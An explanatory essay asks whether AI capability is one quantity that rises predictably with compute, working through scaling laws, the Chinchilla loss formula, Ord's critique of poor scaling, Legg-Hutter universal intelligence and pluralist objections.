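# Intelligence as a scalable resource: is AI capability a quantity that compute and money increase?

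## What it means to say that intelligence scales with compute

Many forecasts about artificial intelligence treat intelligence as a quantity that increases in a regular way as developers use more computing power and money. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, stated the idea plainly in *Three Observations* (2025), writing that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it.

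A logarithm counts multiplications. Three tens multiplied together make 1,000, so the base-10 logarithm of 1,000 is 3, and the logarithm of 10,000 is 4. On Altman's formula, then, a developer who multiplies resources by ten gains one step of intelligence, and has to multiply by ten again to gain another step of the same size. If a $100 million model stands at some level, a $1 billion model stands one step higher and a $10 billion model two steps higher. (The dollar figures are only for illustration, and they assume that a dollar keeps buying the same amount of computing.)

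Forecasters care about this because spending is easier to foresee than discoveries. Companies plan data centres years before they switch them on. If the formula holds, forecasters can add up the planned resources, take the logarithm, and estimate the capability of a model that nobody has trained yet. If it fails, they can learn little from the plan beyond how many chips someone will buy.

The formula packs at least four claims together, and each of them could be true while others are false:

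1. Capability is one dimension. Any two systems stand in a definite order, and the order doesn't depend on which tasks the tester happened to pick.
2. The dimension has meaningful units. A gain of ten points is the same amount of improvement wherever on the scale it happens.
3. Resources reliably move a system along the dimension.
4. The amount a system has carries over to any task or setting, including those where nobody has tested it.

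For short, these are the one-dimension claim, the units claim, the resources claim and the carry-over claim.

Chess illustrates how someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others. Most people would accept that chess programs fall into a single order, from weak to strong, according to who beats whom. This order is usually expressed in Elo ratings, on which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1 in the stronger player's favour and an 800-point lead means odds of 100 to 1. If programs gain 400 points every decade, their progress is linear in Elo but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, which grow tenfold each decade. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that chess programs have improved in roughly this way, so it is unclear whether "linear" or "exponential" describes their progress better. A person can therefore accept one dimension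 for chess and still deny that it has units that would settle whether progress was steady or explosive. The same person can also reject the carry-over claim, since a chess rating is a poor guide to anything except chess results.

### Compute, loss and benchmarks

Compute means computational work. Researchers count it in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, each a single piece of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second. Training compute is the number of operations that go into making a model. Inference compute is the number the finished model uses to answer a question or carry out a task. A developer pays for training once and for inference at every use, and can also use more inference compute on a hard question by letting the model work longer. Altman's "resources" include both kinds of compute,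 along with data.

*Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) describes how a language model is trained. The model begins with random parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Given the words "the cat jumped on the", it assigns a probability to each possible next word. A formula called the loss function compares this prediction with the word that actually came next, and a learning algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the prediction would have been slightly better. This process repeats across an enormous body of text.

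The loss is the model's average error in predicting the next word, and lower is better. It is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next word, averaged over many words. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69, and a model that always gives it one tenth has a loss of about 2.3. Developers measure loss on text they kept out of training, since otherwise a model could do well by memorising.

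A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to the size of the model, the amount of data or the compute. The simplest version is a power law:

L = a × C<sup>−k</sup>

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and a and k are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a given factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. For example, doubling the side of a square quadruples its area, whatever its original size. For loss, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite exponents between 0.07 and 0.35 across tasks in vision, language and audio. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 15% if the exponent is 0.07 and by about 55% if it is 0.35, so a forecaster needs to know which end of the range applies.

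How does one get from a power law for loss to Altman's logarithm? Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log L = log a − k log C

so that minus the logarithm of the loss rises in a straight line as the logarithm of compute rises. Anyone who decides to call −log L "intelligence" has Altman's formula, with each tenfold increase in compute adding a fixed amount. But someone else could just as well call 1/L "intelligence". Then each tenfold increase in compute multiplies intelligence by a fixed factor (about 1.17 if k is 0.07), and intelligence is a power of compute and no longer a logarithm. The training runs and the measurements are identical in the two cases. The power law supports the resources claim as far as loss is concerned, and leaves the units claim where it was.

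A fall in loss doesn't by itself show what the lower loss is good for. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin distinguish a weak scaling hypothesis, that loss falls with compute along a power law, from a strong one, that new cognitive abilities appear unexpectedly as loss falls. They think the weak hypothesis is easy to test but not very interesting by itself, because nobody would pay billions just for better guesses about the next word. They find the strong hypothesis more interesting but argue that nobody can falsify it, because its proponents don't say in advance which abilities will appear or when. This criticism applies to people who treat unpredictability as part of the thesis. It applies less to Altman, who claims that the gains are predictable, although he still needs to explain exactly what one can predict.

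Researchers use benchmarks to measure what models can do beyond predicting text. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring, such as a few hundred mathematics problems scored by the percentage a model gets right. A benchmark stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right, and partly for this reason, forecasters often use two broader measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), produced by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from 41 benchmarks to estimate a single "general capability" score for each model. The time horizon, which the evaluation organisation METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), is the length of task, in the time a skilled human needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

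Both measures rise over time, but this is weak evidence that capability has a single dimension. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds its own capability scale to track what AI services cost for a given quality, reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between capability and release date across 757 models, but notes that almost any competent measure would pass this check. If models have several separate abilities and developers improve most of them every year, a single score will also rise. The paper concludes that its data leave open whether capability has one dimension or several, because different benchmarks cover different models and too few models overlap.

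The resources claim can also hold for overall capability but fail for a particular skill. *AI Cartography* (2026) splits benchmark results into a general factor, the single statistical dimension that accounts for most of what the scores have in common, and factors specific to particular benchmarks. The general factor rises strongly with model size, while the specific factors rise unevenly, and some hardly at all. A forecast based on the overall trend may therefore be accurate for an average score but badly wrong for one particular skill.

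In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains that it measures time horizons mostly on tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that it expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ greatly. It cautions that a two-hour time horizon does not mean a model can do every intellectual task that takes a person two hours. The measure could rank models correctly on tasks like these and still be a poor guide to how well they would manage a hospital ward.

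### Ranks, degrees and kelvins

The units claim needs a little more care, because numbers can carry different amounts of information.

Ranks in a race form an ordinal scale. They give the order in which the runners finished, but not the gaps between them. The first runner might have beaten the second by a hundredth of a second, and the second might have beaten the third by a minute.

Degrees Celsius form an interval scale. Going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase in temperature as going from 20 to 30, so we can compare the sizes of changes. But 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10, because zero on this scale is just the point where water freezes.

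The Kelvin scale is a ratio scale, which has equal steps and a true zero, so "twice as hot" has a meaning. In kelvins the same two temperatures are about 283 and 293, so the warmer one is about 3.5% higher.

Different claims about AI require different measurement scales. "This model is better than that one" requires only an ordinal scale. "Progress is speeding up" requires an interval scale, because it compares the size of this year's gain with last year's. "Twice as capable" requires a ratio scale, and so does "capability is growing exponentially", which means that capability multiplies by the same factor in each period.

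Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, argues that existing measures of AI support only the ordinal statements. Benchmark scores are on a ratio scale, since 20% is exactly double 10%. But people mostly care about the ability behind the score, and doubling the score doesn't necessarily mean doubling the ability. A pupil who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than one who gets 4, but it doesn't follow that she is 50% better.

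A graph makes this mistake easier to make. Suppose that the best models in three successive years score 40%, 60% and 70% on some benchmark. The gains are 20 points and then 10. Progress may have halved, or the second gain may have been the larger one because the last 10 points came from much harder problems. The scores alone show only that each model did better than the one before. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* describes how commonly people plot scores over time, do arithmetic on them and look for speed-ups and turning points. That arithmetic is reliable only if a point represents the same gain in capability everywhere on the scale.

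### Who disputes which claim

People can deny that intelligence is a single quantity and still worry about very powerful AI. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about the dangers of superintelligence, answers no. It grants that extra hardware may not always produce a smarter system and that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power. But it argues that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, and humans still far outstrip chimpanzees. This argument requires a large gap between two kinds of system, but not a scale that covers everything in between.

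There are broadly three views on the four claims. The quantity view, represented here by Altman, accepts all of them in its strongest form, though Altman expects AI agents to be great at some things and surprisingly bad at others, which weakens the carry-over claim. The pluralist view holds that intelligence is a set of different capacities that no single ranking captures. The psychologist Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences is a well-known version for humans, and Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, place it in the tradition behind pluralism about AI. Pluralists dispute the one-dimension claim. If they are right, the units claim and the carry-over claim no longer apply either, because there is no single amount to measure or carry over, but a pluralist can still agree that compute improves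 many capacities one by one. The situated and developmental view holds that skill belongs to an agent in a setting and comes from a history of learning there. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin defend a moderate part of this view. They argue that human abilities such as language grew out of evolution and a long childhood, which language models have not had, so a test that picks out an ability in people may pick out something else, or nothing much, in a model. They don't deny that machines can be intelligent. The situated view mainly disputes the carry-over claim, and its bolder versions also dispute the resources claim, on the grounds that more computing in a data centre is no substitute for learning the work where it is done.

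## The case that compute buys intelligence

The idea that more computing produces more intelligence is older than today's language models. The computer scientist Rich Sutton gave its best-known defence in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay on seventy years of AI research, which concludes that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". His main reason is that the cost of a unit of computation keeps falling exponentially, while researchers tend to work as if their computing power were fixed. If it were, one of the only ways to improve a program would be to build in more human knowledge. But in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake the others.

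Sutton's first example is chess. Many researchers were trying to build strong players' understanding of the game into their programs, but the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on deep search through enormous numbers of possible continuations. The same happened in Go about twenty years later, with the addition of self-play, in which a program learns to judge positions by playing against itself. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed methods that looked for edges and simple solid shapes. Sutton concludes that search and learning are the two methods that seem to scale without limit.

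Sutton chose these cases, and in all of them it was fairly easy to tell whether a program had succeeded. The essay also gives only limited support to the quantity view, because it compares ways of building AI systems and doesn't address whether intelligence is a single amount. Sutton thinks the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so he wants programs to discover them for themselves. Someone who thinks intelligence is a thousand separate skills could accept his whole argument, as long as search and learning can produce those skills.

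A more modest version of the quantity view treats FLOP as a local unit of intelligence. Among language models that share an architecture and follow good training practice, the one that used more FLOP is more intelligent. Dollars are a similar measure of wealth, in that they work fairly well within one country at one time but badly across centuries. FLOP can be a useful measure within this range even without a way to compare language models with animals. Brain size among human species is a rough parallel, although Neanderthals are an awkward case because their brains were about as large as ours.

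People who hold this version usually distinguish intelligence from usefulness. Developers first pretrain a model on a huge amount of text, then fine-tune it to follow instructions. When pretraining took more than 99.9% of the training compute, it was natural to think that intelligence came from pretraining and that fine-tuning merely directed it. That picture is out of date. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report mainly from Google DeepMind, write that the later stages have started to match and overtake pretraining as the most compute-intensive part of training. FLOP could still be the local unit, but one now has to ask what the FLOP were used for, because an operation used to practise programming problems may have a different effect from one used to read the web.

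Altman's version has no such local restriction. He writes in *Three Observations* that it appears you can "spend arbitrary amounts of money and get continuous and predictable gains", citing the scaling laws as evidence. He also observes that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. The price per token (a word or piece of a word) fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. Finally, he observes that the social and economic value of equal steps in intelligence grows super-exponentially, which he takes as a reason for investment to keep growing exponentially. His case therefore depends on what the scaling laws establish and whether the gains are worth their rapidly rising cost.

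### How loss falls as compute rises

These laws go back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, a group mostly at OpenAI that included Dario Amodei, who now heads its rival Anthropic. They trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, then measured the loss on text held out of training.

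The loss fell as a power law in the number of parameters (with an exponent of 0.076), the amount of data (0.095) and compute (0.050), each when the other two weren't limiting the model. Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies the loss by about 0.95, and doubling the compute by about 0.97. The compute exponent is a little below the range that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite.

Two of their other results strengthen the case that compute is what matters. When Kaplan and colleagues kept the number of parameters fixed and changed the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40, the loss hardly changed. When they tested the models on other collections of text, such as books and Wikipedia, the loss was higher by a roughly constant amount, but it improved in step with the loss on the original kind of text. The improvement therefore carried over in a limited sense, from one body of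 text to another.

It is still unclear why cross-entropy loss follows a power law (*What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, 2025). A forecaster who extends the line is therefore relying on its long record, not on a theory that could be used to predict where it stops. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the line has to flatten before the loss reaches zero.

The 2020 work also advised developers on how to divide extra compute between a larger model and more training text, but this advice turned out to be wrong. For ten times the compute, it recommended a model about 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and found that developers should increase both in equal proportion. They traced much of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which makes the adjustments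 to a model smaller as training goes on. The earlier group had used the same schedule for every run, so the shorter runs produced worse models than they could have.

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their advice. DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens of text. They used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a large range of tests. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than 7 percentage points higher than Gopher.

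Experiments on smaller models correctly picked out a better design for a large one, which is impressive. But Gopher and Chinchilla were trained with the same number of FLOP and had different abilities, so FLOP can't measure intelligence unless one adds that the developer used them well. The usual way to add this is to count *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, relative to some reference model. This helps, but it can be circular. If researchers estimate the gain from how well the resulting models perform, effective compute will track performance whatever happens. It can predict performance only if researchers settle on the estimate before training the next model.

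### One worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in a formula:

L = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, "she sat down on the" might continue with "sofa" or "couch", and even an ideal predictor couldn't be certain which. A/N<sup>α</sup> is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D<sup>β</sup> is the extra loss from its limited training data. The constants A, B, α and β determine how large these two extra losses are and how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

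The example uses the constants from 2022: E = 1.693, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.339 and β = 0.285. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, partially reconstructed the original data and re-estimated the constants, so their exact values are less reliable than the general shape. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) notes that the new estimates still support scaling N and D equally, within their margin of error.

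Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so compute is roughly 6 × N × D. For Chinchilla this comes to about 5.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, and the formula gives

L = 1.693 + 0.086 + 0.142 = 1.921

Now multiply the compute by ten. Under equal scaling, N and D each grow by the square root of ten, about 3.16, which means 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. Then

L = 1.693 + 0.058 + 0.102 = 1.853

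Ten times the compute lowered the loss by only about 3.5%, because most of the loss can't be removed. The removable part, which is the two penalties together, fell by about 30%, from 0.228 to 0.160. A second tenfold increase would lower the loss by a further 0.047, compared with 0.067 for the first.

This formula describes the best use of a training budget, which isn't always what a developer wants. Many developers of open models train a smaller model on more text than the formula recommends, because a smaller model costs less to run. Two companies with the same training budget could therefore have good reasons to choose different model sizes and amounts of text.

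### Logarithms and power laws

Altman's logarithm matches a power law exactly if "intelligence" means minus the logarithm of the loss. But someone might instead take him to mean that the loss itself falls by equal steps. Then the logarithm is only an approximation to the power law. If compute grows by a factor C, the two versions are

power law: loss is multiplied by C<sup>−k</sup>

logarithm: loss is multiplied by about 1 − k ln C

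where ln is the natural logarithm. With the 2020 exponent, k = 0.05, they compare as follows.

| Compute multiplied by | Loss multiplied by (power law) | Loss multiplied by (logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.891 | 0.885 |
| 1,000 | 0.708 | 0.655 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.501 | 0.309 |
| 485,000,000 | 0.368 | 0.000 |

The difference between the logarithm and the power law is negligible for a tenfold increase in compute but noticeable for a thousandfold increase. At about 485 million times the compute, the logarithm gives a loss of zero, which would mean predicting every word of every text with certainty. Beyond that, it gives negative losses, which are impossible. The pure power law also fails eventually, because it ignores the floor E. Near the floor, loss falls more slowly than either column suggests. The Chinchilla example gave a 3.5% fall in loss for ten times the compute, while the 2020 law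 gives about 11%.

### A million times the compute for half the loss

In *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), Ord argues that people have been admiring these laws for the wrong reason. Under the 2020 law, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy, defined as one divided by the loss. Halving the loss therefore takes 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, times as much compute. The data required grows as about the 11th power of accuracy, and the number of parameters as about the 13th. Algorithms that computer scientists regard as practical seldom involve powers above 3.

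The famous scaling graphs make it hard to see how slowly accuracy improves with compute, because both axes are logarithmic and the designers stretched them so that the line runs from corner to corner. On the compute graph, the horizontal axis covers many factors of ten, while the vertical axis covers about half of one. Ord adds that each step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to GPT-4 took about 70 times more compute than the last, and that in most fields we would expect some improvement from 70 times the resources. He thinks better algorithms don't change this scaling much. They cut the compute required by a factor of about 3 each year, but each further gain in accuracy still takes the same multiple of the compute needed for the last one. He concludes that the scaling laws are proof of poor but predictable scaling.

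Ord's arithmetic is correct, but half the loss is a strange target, because on the Chinchilla formula no amount of compute could reach it. Half of 1.921 is 0.96, well below the floor of 1.693. Forethought's essay treats the Chinchilla curve as evidence that scaling is even worse than a power law, and for the total loss this is right. Yet the same floor means that much of what Ord counts as a model's inaccuracy is the unpredictability of people's writing. A hundredfold increase in compute halves the removable part of the loss (from 0.228 to 0.113 in the example). That is still a large increase, but far smaller than the millionfold increase Ord calculates for halving the total loss. The result depends on the floor, E, which researchers have to infer from the fit because nobody can observe an ideal predictor.

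Another reply is that small drops in loss can bring large gains in ability. The loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy or don't matter much. Suppose one token in a hundred is the answer to a calculation, and the probability a model gives the right answer rises from 10% to 90%. By any ordinary standard, the model has learned to calculate. Its loss on those tokens falls by ln 9, or about 2.2, but its average loss falls by only 0.022, around 1% of Chinchilla's loss.

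The GPT models give this some support. With an exponent of 0.05, 70 times the compute should lower the loss by about 19%. Ord himself describes GPT-3's text as qualitatively better than GPT-2's, with signs of concepts that the smaller model had missed, so a 19% fall can accompany an obvious improvement. But this reply also weakens the quantity view. If a 1% fall in loss can mean learning arithmetic, another 1% fall could mean slightly better guesses at people's usernames. We can't tell which from the loss alone, so the defender of scaling needs an independent reason to think that lower loss goes with greater ability.

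### Prediction as compression

One such reason is that predicting text and compressing it are the same task, and compressing something well requires finding the structure in it. The list 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on for a thousand terms takes many pages to write out, but anyone who has noticed the rule can write "start at 2 and keep doubling". Facts about chemistry, grammar and human motives also make text more predictable, so a program that compresses all kinds of text extremely well must in some way have picked up a good deal about all of them.

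A model that predicts text better can also compress it further. If a model gives the next token a probability p, a suitable code can store that token in about −log<sub>2</sub> p bits. Dividing the loss by ln 2, about 0.693, therefore gives bits per token. In the Chinchilla example, ten times the compute lowers this figure from 2.77 to 2.67. A passage of 1,000 tokens becomes about 97 bits shorter, which means the larger model gives the actual passage a probability about 10<sup>29</sup> times higher. Measured in bits per token, the same improvement is 3.5%, so anyone who says how much better the model has become has to choose a scale.

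Chinchilla is good evidence that better compression goes with higher benchmark scores. Hoffmann and colleagues chose its design purely to lower the loss on text, and it did better than Gopher across a wide range of tests that they hadn't designed it for. Larger models also tend to have both lower loss and a higher general factor across benchmarks. But both may depend on size, in which case the correlation doesn't show that compression produces the ability.

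Loss is also an imperfect proxy for performance on language tasks, according to *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), which gives this as the reason the Chinchilla work included other tests. Losses are hard to compare across model families, too. Kaplan and colleagues point out that some of the constants in their laws depend on how text is divided into tokens and have no fundamental meaning. Measuring bits per character instead of per token removes much of this problem, but the result still depends on which texts are compressed.

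Gains from inference compute are the clearest evidence against the idea that training loss captures everything a model can do. OpenAI's o1 model solved more problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, when OpenAI let it use more compute while answering. The trained model and its ability to compress text were the same each time. Here too the returns were logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the compute. This fits Altman's formula, which includes inference compute among the resources.

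### Whether value rises faster than cost

Forethought's essay also explains why sensible people might pay for such inefficient scaling. When the first scaling laws were published, the largest training runs were still cheap enough that a big company could afford to make them thousands of times larger. A company that saw a possibility of eventually replacing more than half of all human labour could accept very poor returns along the way. Another reason is the hope that AI systems will at some point become good enough to find better algorithms themselves, including ones that scale better.

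Altman's observation about super-exponential value belongs here. Suppose that each tenfold increase in spending adds one step of intelligence, and that each step multiplies the value of the system by some number m. Everything then depends on whether m is above or below 10. Take a developer who spends $1 billion on a system worth $0.5 billion. If m is 20, the next system costs $10 billion and is worth $10 billion, and the one after that costs $100 billion and is worth $200 billion. If m is 5, the values are $2.5 billion and $12.5 billion, and the losses grow at every step. (All of these figures are invented.)

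"Super-exponential" means that m itself keeps growing, so it will eventually pass 10, but possibly not until after the investors, the electricity or the training data have run out. *Three Observations* gives no measurement of m, and the claim about value is much less well supported than the claim about loss. But it needs fewer assumptions about intelligence than it seems to. Spending and value are both in dollars, so an investor can compare them directly without an intelligence scale. Someone who thinks a "step of intelligence" is meaningless could still accept that value rises faster than cost.

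A modest technical improvement can also produce a large jump in value. If a job has 20 steps, errors are independent, and nobody corrects them along the way, a system that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the whole job without an error about 12% of the time. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time does so about 82% of the time. An employer might pay nothing for the first system and a great deal for the second, so a modest technical gain could be worth more than the one before it. The value may then level off, because going from 99% to 99.9% raises the success rate only to about 98%. After that, further gains in value have to come from longer or harder jobs.

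### Enough compute in principle

The most theoretical argument for the quantity view begins by defining intelligence as a single number. Genewein and colleagues, who include DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, use the Legg-Hutter score, an agent's average performance over every task a computer could describe, with simpler tasks counting for more. An idealised agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. It considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives simpler ones more weight at first, updates the weights as it observes things, and chooses the actions with the best expected results.

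No computer can run AIXI, but some programs approximate it and are guaranteed to improve with more compute. So compute is enough for intelligence in at least one well-defined sense. Genewein and colleagues also suggest that pretraining a large model on internet text roughly approximates the same ideal, because it rewards compression over a very broad range of material. They describe this argument as neither complete nor conclusive.

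One could object that averaging over all computable tasks makes intelligence one-dimensional by definition. Any collection of separate skills has an average, and weighting the tasks differently could reverse the ranking of two systems. The report acknowledges that the average over all computable worlds may not be the relevant measure for systems that have to be useful in ours, and that real systems may be far ahead of people on some tasks and behind on others.

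A bigger practical problem is how much compute simple methods need. Consider a program that looks for the best explanation of some data by trying every possible program in order of length. There are 2<sup>n</sup> programs that are n bits long, so each extra bit doubles the work, and a thousand times the compute lets the search reach only about 10 bits further. The length it can reach grows as the logarithm of compute. Altman's formula has the same form, and Ord similarly says that exponentially rising costs are typical of brute force. A very unintelligent method would therefore also produce a straight line against the logarithm of compute, though this doesn't prove that language models work by brute force.

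Chess shows how much the search method matters. Suppose each position has 30 legal moves and a computer can examine about a billion positions. If it examines every move, it can look about 6 moves ahead. If it can discard all but the 3 best moves each time, it can look about 19 moves ahead. Examining 30 times as many positions would let it look one move further ahead with the first method and three with the second. Genewein and colleagues argue more generally that giving brute-force search more compute fails in nearly all realistic domains, including chess, and that the big advances have come from searching more efficiently.

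This is closer to Sutton's position than his praise for massive search in chess suggests. He objects to researchers writing their own judgement into programs, but he is happy for programs to learn judgement, as the Go programs did from self-play. Such learning also takes compute, so a developer can use compute to give a program judgement that makes later compute more effective. This is probably the best answer to the complaint that scaling is only brute force.

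Genewein and colleagues think more compute helps up to a point. Any assumptions that help a system search, whether programmed or learned, also steer it away from some solutions. If they rule out the right solution, more compute can't find it, and someone has to change the design. They also report that today's models soon plateau as inference compute increases. They conclude that compute suffices in theory, but that continued progress in practice will also need new ideas.

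More compute could still increase what AI can achieve even if no individual system ever gets much beyond the level of a typical human. A developer could run millions of copies, which can work faster than people, share what they learn and divide a problem among themselves. Depending on the work, the group might achieve far more than any human organisation. Many copies can check many candidate drugs at once, but a million similar minds may not find a proof that needs one unusual idea any sooner than one would. Nobody yet knows what share of research and other valuable work a crowd can speed up.

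## The case that intelligence is not one thing

Pluralists think, roughly, that more compute improves many abilities without increasing any single thing that deserves to be called "intelligence". They disagree with the quantity view partly over evidence, but much of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what intelligence is. Oldenburg and colleagues call the opposing idea intelligence realism.

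Realists in this sense believe that one computational process constitutes intelligence wherever it occurs, in people, dolphins or machines (the ontological claim). They think science can discover this process (the epistemological claim), and that we can rank systems by how closely they approximate it (the methodological claim). They accept that intelligent systems can work differently inside, just as two computers can sort the same list of names with different software, one much faster than the other.

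Pluralists deny all three claims. They hold that intelligence consists of several processes with no common measure, and that scientists can understand each process only in the surroundings where it evolved, because those surroundings are part of the process. They conclude that comparing the intelligence of different kinds of system is impossible or meaningless.

Many researchers hold intermediate views. One might believe that a single process underlies intelligence but still test each domain separately, because nobody has a good universal test.

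### How a desert ant gets home

Desert ants live in terrain with almost no landmarks. An ant finds its way back to the nest by keeping track of how far it has walked and in which directions. If it has gone 30 metres east and then 40 metres north, the nest is 50 metres away, roughly to the south-west. This method, called path integration, would be terrible in a forest full of obstacles, where steering by landmarks works much better. Oldenburg and colleagues use the ant to challenge realists. Each method is best in its own surroundings, so either no method is universally best, or what is best depends on the context.

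Realists can answer that ants and forest animals are solving the same abstract problem, planning a path under uncertainty, and differ only in how they implement the solution. Pluralists reply that human observers impose the description "path planning" on the ant, which has no such problem. They hold that the ant follows chemical gradients that happened to help its ancestors survive, and that humans and ants are different agents with different problems.

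This rejoinder isn't very convincing, partly because it changes the example. The ant was first described as calculating its way home from distance and direction, and if it does that, it isn't merely following chemical gradients. A ship's navigator without landmarks can do the same calculation, and both calculations have a right answer because the nest and the harbour are in definite places. So the ant and the navigator seem to share a problem. That lets us compare them at finding their way home, but the realist also needs a way to combine that skill with all their others into one ranking, and a shared problem doesn't provide one.

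Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge a problem with pluralism. If we should judge every creature only by how well it copes in its own surroundings, then every species that has survived is intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that other properties then become more useful, such as how dangerous a system is to other agents, or how efficient it is given its surroundings. These properties are relative to particular agents and places, so they don't bring back a universal scale.

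A more moderate pluralist can avoid the difficulty by comparing systems one ability at a time and denying only that the abilities add up to an overall ranking. That denial is enough to reject the claim that intelligence has one dimension. In the same way, we can say that one person has a stronger grip than another, and that a third has stronger legs, without believing in a total amount of strength.

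### A formula for universal intelligence

The realist's best reply would be an actual formula that ranks everything. The most developed candidate comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, who collected definitions from psychologists and boiled them down to one: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

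Here π is an agent, meaning any rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, such as a game of chess or a maze, responds to each action with an observation and a reward. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. The factor 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit. The agent's universal intelligence, Υ, is the sum (Σ) of its weighted expected rewards over all environments in E.

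Some weighting is unavoidable, because there are infinitely many environments and they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter chose theirs because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. A test might ask for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 and expect 10. But the formula 2k<sup>4</sup> − 20k<sup>3</sup> + 70k<sup>2</sup> − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 as its first four terms, followed by 58. Most people would say that 10 is the intelligent answer. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes Legg and Hutter's attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor.

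The choice of weights can decide who is more intelligent. Suppose there are only two environments, a coin game and a maze, and the shortest description of the coin game takes 3 bits, so that its weight is 1/8. Agent A is good at the coin game and agent B is good at the maze. (All the numbers are invented, and real descriptions would be much longer.)

| | Reward in coin game | Reward in maze | Score if maze takes 5 bits | Score if maze takes 4 bits |
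|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.103 | 0.106 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.091 | 0.119 |

If the maze takes 5 bits to describe, A's score is 0.8/8 + 0.1/32, or about 0.103, and A is more intelligent than B. If the description is one bit shorter, the maze's weight doubles and B is more intelligent than A, even though neither agent has changed.

The description might be shorter because its length depends on the reference machine, which is in effect the programming language we write it in. A language with a built-in command for mazes would give mazes very short descriptions. A program can translate between any two such languages, so switching changes all lengths by at most the length of the translator. Mathematicians usually ignore this difference, but here the length is in an exponent, so a translator of 100 bits could change an environment's weight by a factor of up to 2<sup>100</sup>,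 or about 10<sup>30</sup>.

Legg and Hutter admit that a different reference machine can change the ranking. They expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if we use only simple machines, though they had found no elegant way to choose the right one. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that some choice of machine puts AIXI, the ideal agent with the highest score under the original weights, as close as you like to the bottom of the scale. Another choice puts any computable agent as close as you like to the top. For example, a machine can put nearly all the weight on a world that gives full reward for following an arbitrary routine and no reward ever again after a departure from it. An agent that follows the routine then scores as almost perfectly intelligent. Leike and Hutter call the measure "entirely subjective".

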